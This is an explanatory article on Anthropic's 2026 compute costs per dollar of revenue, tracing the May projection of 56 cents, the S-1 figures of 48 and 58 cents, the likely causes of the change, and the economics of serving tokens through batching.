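# Anthropic's compute costs per dollar of revenue in 2026

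## What is the 56-cent figure, and where does it come from?

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, that develops the Claude models. In October 2026 it publicly filed its plan to list shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its largest cost is compute, the computing capacity (mostly AI chips in data centres) it uses to develop and run its models. In May 2026 Anthropic told investors it expected compute to cost 56 cents for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of the year, down from 71 cents in the first. Based on the accounts in its later stock-market filings, the cost was about 48 cents in the second quarter and about 58 cents in the third. These two figures are calculated from multiples in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

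### What Anthropic sells, and what it needs compute for

Anthropic sells the use of its models. A customer sends Claude a question, a document or a task, and gets back text, code or files. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for each token the models read or write. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. Sacra puts usage-based charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%.

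In the autumn of 2026, Opus 5.5, a Claude model for complex coding and professional work, cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. A customer who requested a 5,000-token summary of a 50,000-token report would pay 30 cents, including 20 cents for the reading. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) may make many such requests as it reads a company's code, edits files and runs tests, and the customer pays for each one. Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly price for a usage allowance, from $20 for the Pro plan to $200 for the larger of the two Max plans. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance brings in the same revenue as one on the same plan who rarely logs in, but uses far more compute.

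Anthropic gets its computing capacity largely through agreements with other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In May 2026, for example, it agreed to take over from SpaceX the entire output of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, Quartz reported that month.

The chips do two jobs, serving and training. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model, including experiments and failed runs. If customers send twice as many requests of the same kind, serving them takes roughly twice the computing, unless Anthropic finds a more efficient method. Anthropic decides how much training to do, so training doesn't automatically increase with demand, and the company pays for it before the new model has earned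 anything.

### The figures of May 2026

The Wall Street Journal published the 56-cent figure on 20 May 2026, after seeing financial projections Anthropic had shared with investors during a funding round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* gives the fullest retelling. Anthropic had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and projected $10.9 billion for the second, which runs from April to June. It expected compute costs to fall from 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to 56 cents in the second. It also expected its first operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments.

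The profit was news because Anthropic had told investors the previous summer that it did not expect a profitable full year until at least 2028. One profitable quarter in 2026 is compatible with that guidance, but few people who had read it probably expected one so soon.

The number of cents is the compute ratio, and the formula is short:

compute ratio = compute expense ÷ revenue in the same period

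Multiplying the ratio by revenue gives compute spending of about $6.1 billion for the second quarter (56% of $10.9 billion) and about $3.4 billion for the first (71% of $4.8 billion). By these derived figures, Anthropic expected to spend about $2.7 billion more on compute in the second quarter than in the first, an increase of almost 80%. The ratio fell because Anthropic expected revenue to grow faster, by about 127%. It expected each additional dollar of revenue to come with about 44 cents of additional compute spending, which lowered the average from 71 cents to 56.

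Of each projected dollar of revenue, compute would take 56 cents and operating profit would be about 5 cents. That leaves 39 cents, or about $4.2 billion in total, for salaries, sales, administration and every other operating cost that Anthropic counted. This split is also derived, and it assumes that the 56 cents cover all of the company's compute, both training and serving.

### Why the ratio is neither a bill nor a margin

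It is tempting to read a falling ratio as a falling bill, or as evidence that Claude's answers have become cheaper to produce. Neither follows. Suppose a small company sells automatic transcripts of recorded meetings, using a speech model that it trains itself on rented computers. Its accounts for two quarters might look like this:

| Invented company | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
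| Revenue | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Compute for serving | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Compute for training | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Total compute | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Salaries and all other costs | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Compute ratio | 70 cents | 55 cents |
| Gross margin | 70% | 70% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$15,000 | $30,000 |

Anthropic's compute bill rose by more than half, but its compute costs per dollar of revenue fell by 15 cents. Serving cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue in both quarters. The drop came from training, because training costs rose only a little while revenue doubled.

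Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of delivering the product, but before subtracting research, sales and administration costs. In the example, serving is the only direct cost, and gross margin stays at 70% throughout. Training counts as research, so it does not affect gross margin. Operating profit also subtracts training, salaries and all other operating costs, so the company could move from loss to profit while its gross margin stayed the same.

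If the company instead spent $40,000 serving its second-quarter customers and $70,000 on training, its total compute would still be $110,000, its ratio 55 cents and its operating profit $30,000, but its gross margin would be 80%. Companies with the same ratio can therefore have different gross margins. Anthropic's ratio does not establish a gross margin either because, as Sacra points out, it includes spending beyond serving customers.

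*Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) explains that operating profit shows whether a business covers costs such as salaries, compute and research, before interest and taxes are deducted. Net income also includes interest, taxes and other items below operating profit, none of which enter the compute ratio. For Anthropic, the largest of these items have been non-cash. Changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026.

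### How firm the May figures were

The Journal's story appeared on the 50th day of the 91-day second quarter, so the revenue and compute costs for the remaining six weeks were estimates. Some coverage didn't reflect this. In the summary at the top of *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*, The Decoder wrote that the company had cut its compute costs to 56 cents, though it correctly called the figure an expectation later in the article.

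On revenue of $10.9 billion, each cent of compute cost per dollar of revenue equals $109 million, and the projected profit is only about five cents per dollar. If compute had cost 62 cents instead of 56 and everything else had gone as planned, Anthropic would have made an operating loss.

Several newsrooms had the main figures. Quartz credits the $559 million to Reuters, which cited a person familiar with the matter. *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* (Curry, 2026) credits the Financial Times. According to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion in Q2 Revenue*, CNBC and Bloomberg confirmed the projections independently. The ratio has less support because Quartz, PYMNTS and The Decoder all take the 71 and 56 cents from the Journal.

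A harder problem was that it was unclear from outside how Anthropic had calculated the figure. The Journal cautioned that "it is unclear what accounting methods Anthropic has used", because a private company does not have to follow the reporting rules for public ones. The choice of method can change the ratio considerably. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloud company sells a customer $100 worth of Claude and keeps $20, and that the work takes $50 of compute. If Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and treats the $20 as a selling cost, the ratio is 50 cents. If it books only the $80 it receives, the ratio is 62.5 cents. Anthropic does sell through cloud platforms, and its investors' figures in May came with no public account of which method it used.

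The newsletter writer Ed Zitron was much more skeptical than the Journal. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, he guessed, and said he was guessing, that Anthropic might be booking customers' prepayments as revenue before doing the work, which would raise revenue and hold down compute costs in the same quarter. He also pointed to a temporary discount in the SpaceX contract, and that discount is documented. Later evidence weakens the prepayment theory. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion from the company's amended filing, more than the projection Zitron suspected of being inflated.

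The $559 million profit figure counts the cost of training models but leaves out stock-based pay, the shares that employees receive as part of their compensation. Stock-based pay is a real expense to the other shareholders because it shrinks their portion of the company. Leaving it out makes the profit larger but doesn't affect the compute ratio. Zitron calls the figure "EBITDA profitability", which is his own reading. EBITDA also leaves out depreciation, the gradual writing-down of equipment, which operating profit normally counts as a cost.

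Anthropic prepared these numbers for prospective investors, and on 28 May, eight days after the story, it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Zitron believes the company leaked the projections deliberately to help the fundraising. He offers no evidence of who passed them to the Journal, and the timing fits a leak by an investor equally well. A company raising money has an obvious reason to show its best quarter. It also has some reason to choose a number it can beat, since the new shareholders would learn the actual result within weeks.

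Anthropic warned investors that it might not remain profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on compute. Engadget's *Anthropic is reportedly about to have its first profitable quarter* went further than the Journal's report, saying that the company did not expect profits in the quarters that followed. Rijo reports that Anthropic did make an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

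## What did the IPO filing show the ratio to be?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs were about 48 cents per dollar of revenue, below the 56 cents the company had projected in May. The 48-cent figure and the 58 cents for the third quarter come from the company's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

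In August, Bloomberg saw documents that put second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). That beat the projection, but compute costs were still missing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October, with accounts up to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter.

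### The ratio by quarter

Anthropic reports its computing costs as compute and infrastructure expense, which covers both serving customers and research. The table compares this expense with revenue. A dagger marks calculated figures, and the others appear in the filing or in published analyses of it.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Compute per dollar of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
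|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | $0.944 billion† | $2.51 | $0.40† |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | $1.390 billion† | $1.77† | $0.57† |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | $2.047 billion† | $1.48† | $0.68† |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion† | – | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | $3.385 billion† | $0.72† | $1.40† |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | $5.560 billion† | $0.48 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 | $1.72 |

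The last two columns show the same ratio in two forms. When compute costs 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic earns $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic uses the second form when it explains its results in the filing, so a higher number there is an improvement.

Two published figures are enough to work out compute expense for the first two quarters of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that the expense then rose 77.4% to $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Dividing by 1.774 undoes the rise:

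second quarter: $9.863 billion ÷ 1.774 = $5.560 billion

first quarter: $8.945 billion − $5.560 billion = $3.385 billion

The 77.4% figure is rounded, so the second-quarter result could be off by up to about $2 million, too little to change the ratio.

In *AI*, a newsletter post about the S-1, Parekh (2026) gives revenue of $376 million for the first quarter of 2025 and compute costs of about $2.51 per dollar of revenue, or about $944 million. EconoTimes puts compute expense for the first half of 2025 at $2.334 billion, which leaves $1.390 billion for the second quarter. Sacra's total for the first nine months is $4.381 billion, which leaves $2.047 billion for the third quarter.

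Parekh writes that compute costs grew 300%, or quadrupled, between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Four times the 2025 figure of $1.390 billion is $5.560 billion, which matches the figure calculated backwards from the third quarter. For revenue, subtracting the first quarter from the half-year total gives $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* gives the same figure. These checks guard against copying errors and bad arithmetic, but they aren't independent evidence of what Anthropic spent, because the compute figures all come from the same filing.

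The fourth quarter of 2025 has no compute figure because the 2025 totals that EconoTimes and Sacra quote stop at six and nine months. Revenue in that quarter was $2.040 billion, slightly less than the $2.047 billion Anthropic had spent on compute in the quarter before. Compute spending rose in every other period in the table. Unless it fell in the fourth quarter, Anthropic was still spending at least a dollar on compute per dollar of revenue at the end of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was then the first in the table in which revenue covered compute spending.

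### Did Anthropic use the same measure in May?

The 56 and 48 cents are only comparable if both count the same costs and the same revenue. The first quarter of 2026 had ended seven weeks before the Journal published its story, so the 71 cents that Anthropic gave investors for that quarter was a result, or close to one, and not a forecast. A large difference between that number and the S-1's figure for the same quarter would have suggested a different method.

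The figures in the S-1 give a ratio of between 71 and 72 cents, slightly closer to 72, which is almost the same as the 71 cents from May. The small difference is probably due to revenue, since investors saw first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion in May, while the S-1 has $4.731 billion. Dividing the S-1's $3.385 billion of compute by $4.8 billion gives 70.5 cents, which rounds to 71. The two ratios could measure different things and happen to match in one quarter, but a May figure that left out most of the training costs, for example, would almost certainly have been much lower.

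The match also reduces the concern about accounting methods, because it suggests that Anthropic didn't switch methods between May and October. If it had booked cloud-platform sales at full price in May and only its own share in the S-1, first-quarter revenue would probably have fallen by more than the 1% or 2% difference between the two figures. The match doesn't establish which method Anthropic uses.

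### The compute bill grew

Anthropic spent about $2.2 billion more on compute in the second quarter than in the first, an increase of 64%. The ratio fell because revenue rose faster, by 144%. If revenue had stayed flat, the increase in compute spending would have raised the ratio to $1.18 per dollar of revenue. If compute spending had stayed flat instead, the ratio would have dropped to 29 cents.

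Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly compute expense grew about tenfold while its quarterly revenue grew about 45-fold. Compute spending rose in every quarter for which a figure is available, including the quarters in which the ratio fell fastest.

In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $6.824 billion higher than in the first and compute expense was $2.175 billion higher, or about 32 cents of additional compute expense per additional dollar of revenue. The May projection had implied 44 cents. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.401 billion and compute expense by $4.303 billion, or about 80 cents per additional dollar. This raised the average compute expense per dollar of revenue from 48 cents in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Dina (2026) also reports the 58-cent figure in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom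 backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth slowed from 144% to about 47% in that quarter. The ratio rose because compute spending grew faster, by 77%, partly through $5.0 billion of expensive capacity that Anthropic bought under short-term commitments. If compute spending had grown by 30%, the ratio would have fallen again, to about 43 cents, despite the slower revenue growth. The third-quarter ratio was still lower than every available figure for the quarters before the second quarter of 2026.

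### Projection and outcome

The second quarter turned out better than projected on both sides of the ratio:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Projected in May | Outcome in the S-1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | +$0.655 billion† (6%) |
| Compute expense | $6.104 billion† | $5.560 billion† | −$0.544 billion† (9%) |
| Compute ratio | 56 cents | 48 cents | −8 cents† |

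Higher revenue accounts for about 3 cents of the 8-cent difference between the projected and actual ratios, and lower compute spending accounts for about 5. With the actual revenue and the projected compute expense, the ratio would have been 52.8 cents. Using the actual compute expense as well lowers it to 48.1 cents. Changing the compute expense first gives almost the same split. The May figures were rounded, but lower spending accounts for the larger part at any values consistent with the rounding.

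Anthropic beat the projected 56 cents mainly because it spent less on compute than planned. Its compute spending rose 64% from the previous quarter, while its projection had implied an increase of about 80%. The ratio fell from 72 cents because revenue grew faster than compute spending.

The quarterly total alone doesn't show why Anthropic spent less than planned. Cheaper serving, postponed training runs or late data centre openings could each explain it, or the projection may have been conservative.

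Anthropic's projection of 56 cents was for the second quarter alone, and the actual ratio for that quarter was 48 cents. The original S-1 had half-year totals, which EconoTimes reported as $8.945 billion of compute against $16.286 billion of revenue, or 55 cents per dollar. That figure averages the second quarter with the first, when the ratio was 72 cents and revenue was much lower. The ratio for the first nine months of 2026 is about 57 cents, and both it and the half-year ratio are close to the projection by coincidence.

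### Which figures are audited

None of the quarterly figures for 2026 are audited. Rijo points this out about the interim financial statements in the amendment, which run to 30 September. SEC rules do require the annual statements in an S-1 to be audited, and this covers Anthropic's revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and the $386 million for 2024 that Parekh quotes.

The quarterly revenue figures for 2025 are interim too, but they have to add up to an audited total, so if one were too high, another would have to be too low. The 2026 quarters have no such check until an auditor has reviewed the full year. Mistakenly booking a bill for June capacity in July, for example, would lower the second-quarter ratio and raise the third-quarter ratio without changing the nine-month figure.

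The quarterly accounts are much stronger evidence than the May projection because they describe periods that had already ended, and because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a registration statement once it has taken effect. The SEC doesn't vouch for the numbers, however, and the cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

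Some of the revenue may also not last. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. The company gives no quarterly split, as Cape Fear Advisors note, so it's impossible to adjust the quarterly figures of 48 and 58 cents. For the full nine months, removing that revenue while leaving compute spending unchanged would raise the ratio from 57 cents to 60 or 61. The actual increase would be smaller, because Anthropic would also spend less on compute if it stopped serving those customers.

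## Why did revenue grow faster than the compute bill?

Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 because customers used Claude much more and paid for most of that use by the token. Serving the extra requests took more compute, but most of Anthropic's compute goes to research, which doesn't have to grow with demand. That alone could explain the fall from about 72 cents of compute per dollar of revenue to 48. More expensive models, usage limits and fuller use of machines may also have contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

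### Run-rate revenue through 2026

Run-rate revenue is revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a year. Companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) explains. The last column of the table divides the run rate by 12 to get back to a monthly figure.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per month (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $0.75 billion |
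| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| March | $19 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May | over $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
| End of July | over $65 billion | $5.4 billion |
| End of October | $80 billion | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic (2026) gave the figures for December and April when it announced a chip deal on 6 April. Willison quotes the company's announcements for February and May, and the March figure comes from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Axios gives the July figure, and Sacra estimated the October one.

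The revenue in the S-1 supports the run rates Anthropic announced, including the $30 billion that Ed Zitron doubted. Second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion averages $3.85 billion a month, or $46 billion a year, which is close to the run rate Anthropic announced mid-quarter.

Much of the second quarter's growth had already happened when the quarter began. Anthropic's annual run rate had reached $30 billion by the first week of April. If it had stayed there, the company would have earned $7.5 billion in the quarter, 59% more than in the first. Revenue at that rate would have produced about 40% of the increase between the two quarters.

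Revenue also grew faster than Anthropic had forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company told investors its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, but the run rate reached $65 billion. A company that orders computing capacity to match its forecast and then sells more than expected will earn more revenue per machine than it planned.

Most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, after allowing for those who left. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April.

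### Claude Code and other agents

A customer's spending can grow that fast without a matching increase in staff because agents use many more tokens than chats do. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook, describes how an agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again, often dozens of times. On each pass, the agent rereads everything accumulated so far.

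If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of code and instructions and each step adds 2,000 more, it reads 580,000 tokens over 20 steps, 58 times as many as a chat model that reads the original 10,000 once. At $5 per million tokens, the reading costs $2.90 instead of 5 cents. Anthropic charges less for text that a model has recently read. With the 90% discount listed in *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous analysis of the company's finances, the agent's reading would cost about 51 cents, still ten times as much as the chat.

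Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, as a research preview in February 2025. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $1 billion that November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital. The $2.5 billion was about 18% of Anthropic's run rate, which was then $14 billion. The company's run rate had grown by about $5 billion since the end of December, and Claude Code can account for at most $1.5 billion, or 30%, of that growth.

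Those figures understate agents' total contribution, because other companies build their own coding agents on Claude and pay for the tokens directly. The figures also predate the steepest growth, between March and May, so Claude Code's share of the second-quarter increase could be quite different.

Anthropic also released Cowork, an agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. According to the S-1, its early adoption was faster than Claude Code's at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). But Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, so Cowork probably contributed much less to revenue than coding did.

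The ratio of compute costs to revenue falls only because research compute is now spread over more revenue. Agents don't lower the ratio by themselves, because serving compute grows along with the revenue they bring in.

### Metered use and flat subscriptions

That reasoning applies to metered customers, who pay for each token and brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It applies to subscribers, who brought in $6.9 billion, only when they pay for use beyond their allowance.

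Rolfes' sample agent task, which reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, costs a metered customer 60 cents on Opus 4.8. The table compares that customer with a subscriber on the $200 Max plan. For illustration, it assumes that each task costs Anthropic 20 cents to serve and that the plan's allowance covers every task.

| Tasks per month | Serving cost | Metered revenue | Serving cost per dollar, metered | Subscription revenue | Serving cost per dollar, subscription |
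|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $60 | $0.33 | $200 | $0.10 |
| 500 | $100 | $300 | $0.33 | $200 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $600 | $0.33 | $200 | $1.00 |

Serving the metered customer costs 33 cents per dollar of revenue at any level of use. The subscriber is more profitable than the metered customer up to 333 tasks a month and less profitable beyond that. Heavy subscribers therefore raise the overall cost per dollar of revenue, and light ones lower it.

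There is little sign that a shift from subscriptions to metered billing lowered the ratio. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that metered customers brought in about $13.1 billion, or 80% of revenue, in the first half of the year. Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month totals gives a metered share of 78% for the third quarter. The share could still have changed between the first and second quarters, which the half-year figure combines.

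Metered billing also lets customers spend more than they intend. Willison cites an AI consultant who told Axios in May that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. The claim is anonymous and hard to believe, since that client alone would have accounted for about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the time. But worry about AI bills was widespread. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America on 2 June as entering a phase of "sticker shock". Any wasted usage in the second quarter still counted as revenue, but customers who found it could cut their spending as quickly as it had risen.

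### Prices and model mix

Revenue can also outgrow compute if customers pay more per token. These were the list prices per million tokens around the second quarter:

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 |
| Sonnet 4 series | $3 | $15 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 |

*Private Company Research Note* lists the Haiku and Sonnet prices as of the spring. Rolfes lists the other two prices as of 17 July, shortly after the quarter ended, and says Anthropic held its Opus price while competitors sold cheaper models. Nothing in these sources suggests a general price increase in the second quarter, and Anthropic's price cuts affected revenue only in the third.

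Without a price increase, the average price could rise only if customers moved to more expensive models. If the number of tokens had grown by 64%, as compute spending did, the average price per token would have had to rise by 49% to produce the revenue Anthropic reported. Opus cost 67% more than Sonnet, so if customers had used only Sonnet in the first quarter, they would have had to move almost three quarters of their tokens to Opus within three months.

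The best available data on model mix are from July. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a breakdown by the corporate card company Ramp, which estimates spending by model from the bills of 70,000 businesses. Opus 4.8 took 28% of spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 took 8.3% and Fable 5, a more expensive model, took 8%. The listed Opus versions together took about 41%, compared with 13% for Sonnet and 1% for Haiku. The ten models listed cover only 63% of that spending.

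Customers were therefore spending heavily on Opus just after the second quarter, but they may have been doing so in January too. Shares of spending also exaggerate the use of expensive models, because an Opus token costs five times as much as a Haiku token. Willison takes Fable's modest share as a sign that its price put customers off, which is some evidence against a rush to the most expensive models.

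When customers move to a more expensive model, serving costs per dollar of revenue don't necessarily fall either. If Opus costs customers five times as much as Haiku and needs five times the compute, serving takes the same share of revenue on both. The customers' higher spending would still help cover the research bill.

### Scarce capacity

Anthropic commits to computing capacity before it knows how much customers will use. Suppose a rented server costs $10 an hour and can handle $40 worth of requests in that time. At 40% of its capacity it earns $16, so compute costs 63 cents per dollar of revenue. At 80% it earns $32, and the cost falls to 31 cents, even though the rent and the software's efficiency haven't changed.

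When demand exceeds supply, the company also has to choose whom to serve. Limiting subscribers' usage frees capacity for customers who pay for what they use, while the subscribers' monthly fees stay the same. This can raise revenue per machine, as long as frustrated subscribers don't cancel. The company can also move machines from research to serving customers, which raises revenue without changing the total compute bill.

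Anthropic was short of capacity in the spring. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026) reported on 6 April that strong demand had already forced the company to cap tokens in Claude Code. The agreement announced that day did not relieve the shortage in the short term, because the roughly 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips it covers will be available only from 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026).

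SpaceX provided relief sooner, when Anthropic agreed in May to take over its Colossus 1 data centre. This was the first in a series of agreements, signed between May and October, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The SpaceX contract may also have lowered the second-quarter ratio through its price. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month. Two months at that rate would have cost $2.5 billion, but Anthropic's entire compute expense rose by only $2.175 billion in the quarter. The contract's temporary discount, or a gradual start, probably kept part of the cost out of the second quarter. Every $500 million saved this way would have lowered the ratio by about 4 cents. The saving would be smaller if accounting rules required Anthropic to spread the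 discount over the life of the contract.

The clearest sign that Anthropic was getting more revenue from capacity it already had is the change between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives two figures for fourth-quarter revenue per dollar of compute, 67 cents and 69 cents. They imply a compute bill of about $3.0 billion, or roughly $1.47 per dollar of revenue. In the first quarter, the bill rose by only 11% to 14% while revenue rose by 132%, so compute cost per dollar of revenue halved. Anthropic must have served most of the new demand on machines that had been idle or doing research, or served it more efficiently.

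Additional capacity is very profitable when customers are waiting for it. Parekh describes a planned site in Louisiana where investors and analysts estimate that $200 million a month of leased chips could bring in $1.3 billion of revenue. That is about 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, assuming Anthropic uses the whole site to serve customers rather than for training.

### How much each cause can explain

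*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates from the S-1 that less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is less than $3.0 billion, or about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The estimate gives two limiting cases for the fall in compute costs per dollar of revenue, a fall of about 23 cents before rounding.

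In the first case, serving cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue in both quarters, with no change in prices, efficiency or the load on each machine. The rest of the compute bill rose by 37% in dollars but fell from about 54 cents per dollar of revenue to 30. Growth in usage would explain the entire fall.

At the other extreme, if Anthropic spent the same amount on serving in both quarters, just under $1.5 billion, while revenue more than doubled, serving would have fallen from about 32 cents per dollar to 13. A drop that large in a single quarter would take a combination of higher prices, fuller use of the machines and more efficient software, and it would still account for only 19 of the 23 cents. Unless the serving bill shrank, at least 4 or 5 cents of the fall came from research compute growing more slowly than revenue.

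The first case is probably closer to the truth, because it requires nothing unusual except the growth in usage. A move to more expensive models is the least supported cause, since there is no breakdown by model for the months before July. Scarcity has better support, but its effect is hard to isolate because busier machines and more efficient ones both raise revenue per dollar of compute. Separating the two would take quarterly figures for serving costs, tokens sold and machine use, none of which are in the published totals.

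A shortage of capacity doesn't guarantee a low ratio, either. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT, according to Patience. Capacity was evidently still short that autumn, after a quarter in which the ratio had risen to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. By then Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice.

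## How does a token become cheaper to serve?

Serving a token takes up a little time on a chip, and the token costs whatever that time costs. Engineers usually do the calculation for a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the chip ÷ millions of tokens it produces in an hour

A token becomes cheaper to serve only if an hour of chip time becomes cheaper or the chip produces more tokens in that hour. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost about $0.83. If the chip is busy only half the time, it produces 1.8 million tokens an hour for the same rent, and the cost per million doubles to about $1.67.

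### What an hour on a chip costs

A token seller's infrastructure costs are largely chip depreciation, the cloud company's margin, the data centre and electricity, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A company that owns its chips avoids the cloud company's margin. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) puts the total cost of depreciation, electricity and maintenance for the A800, an Nvidia chip, at about $0.79 an hour, within a usual range of $0.51 to $0.99.

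Rented chips cost more, and prices vary widely. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, uses $6.98 an hour, Microsoft's on-demand list price for a version of the same chip. With the same model and software, that difference makes every token 3.5 times as expensive. Patil estimates that customers pay roughly 30% to 70% of the on-demand price if they reserve capacity or accept spare machines that the cloud company can take back. Anthropic's price depends on its contracts, but the techniques below lower the cost per token at any hourly price.

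### Batching

A model reads the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and then writes the reply one token at a time. For each token of the reply, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from its memory. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle when it serves a single customer.

Suppose the $3 chip runs a model with 50 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 100 gigabytes, and its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can read all the parameters 40 times a second, so one customer gets 40 tokens a second. If the chip serves 25 customers at once, each pass produces 25 tokens, one for each customer.

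| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $20.83 |
| 5 | 200 | $4.17 |
| 25 | 1,000 | $0.83 |

This technique, called batching, raises the number of tokens per hour without changing the hourly price. In the example, every customer's reply still arrives at 40 tokens a second. Real replies eventually slow down as batches grow, because the chip also has to store and reread separate data for each conversation, and because in a large enough batch the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

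Patil measured how much this matters on rented H100 chips. He ran three open models at two levels of numerical precision and sent each setup between 1 and 200 requests a second, with prompts of 512 tokens and replies of 256. One of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25. Both figures follow from the formula. Mixtral ran on two chips that together cost $13.96 an hour, and at one request a second they produced only about 256 tokens a second. To reach $0.87, they must have produced about 4,500 tokens a second.

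Across all six setups, the cost at one request a second was between 17.5 and 36.3 times the cost at full load. These are small models with artificial prompts, and a company with Anthropic's traffic wouldn't leave many chips that close to idle. But the measurements show why "busy" is ambiguous in the formula. Patil points out that the standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip can be high even at one request a second, when tokens are very expensive, because a single running task is enough for the chip to count as occupied.

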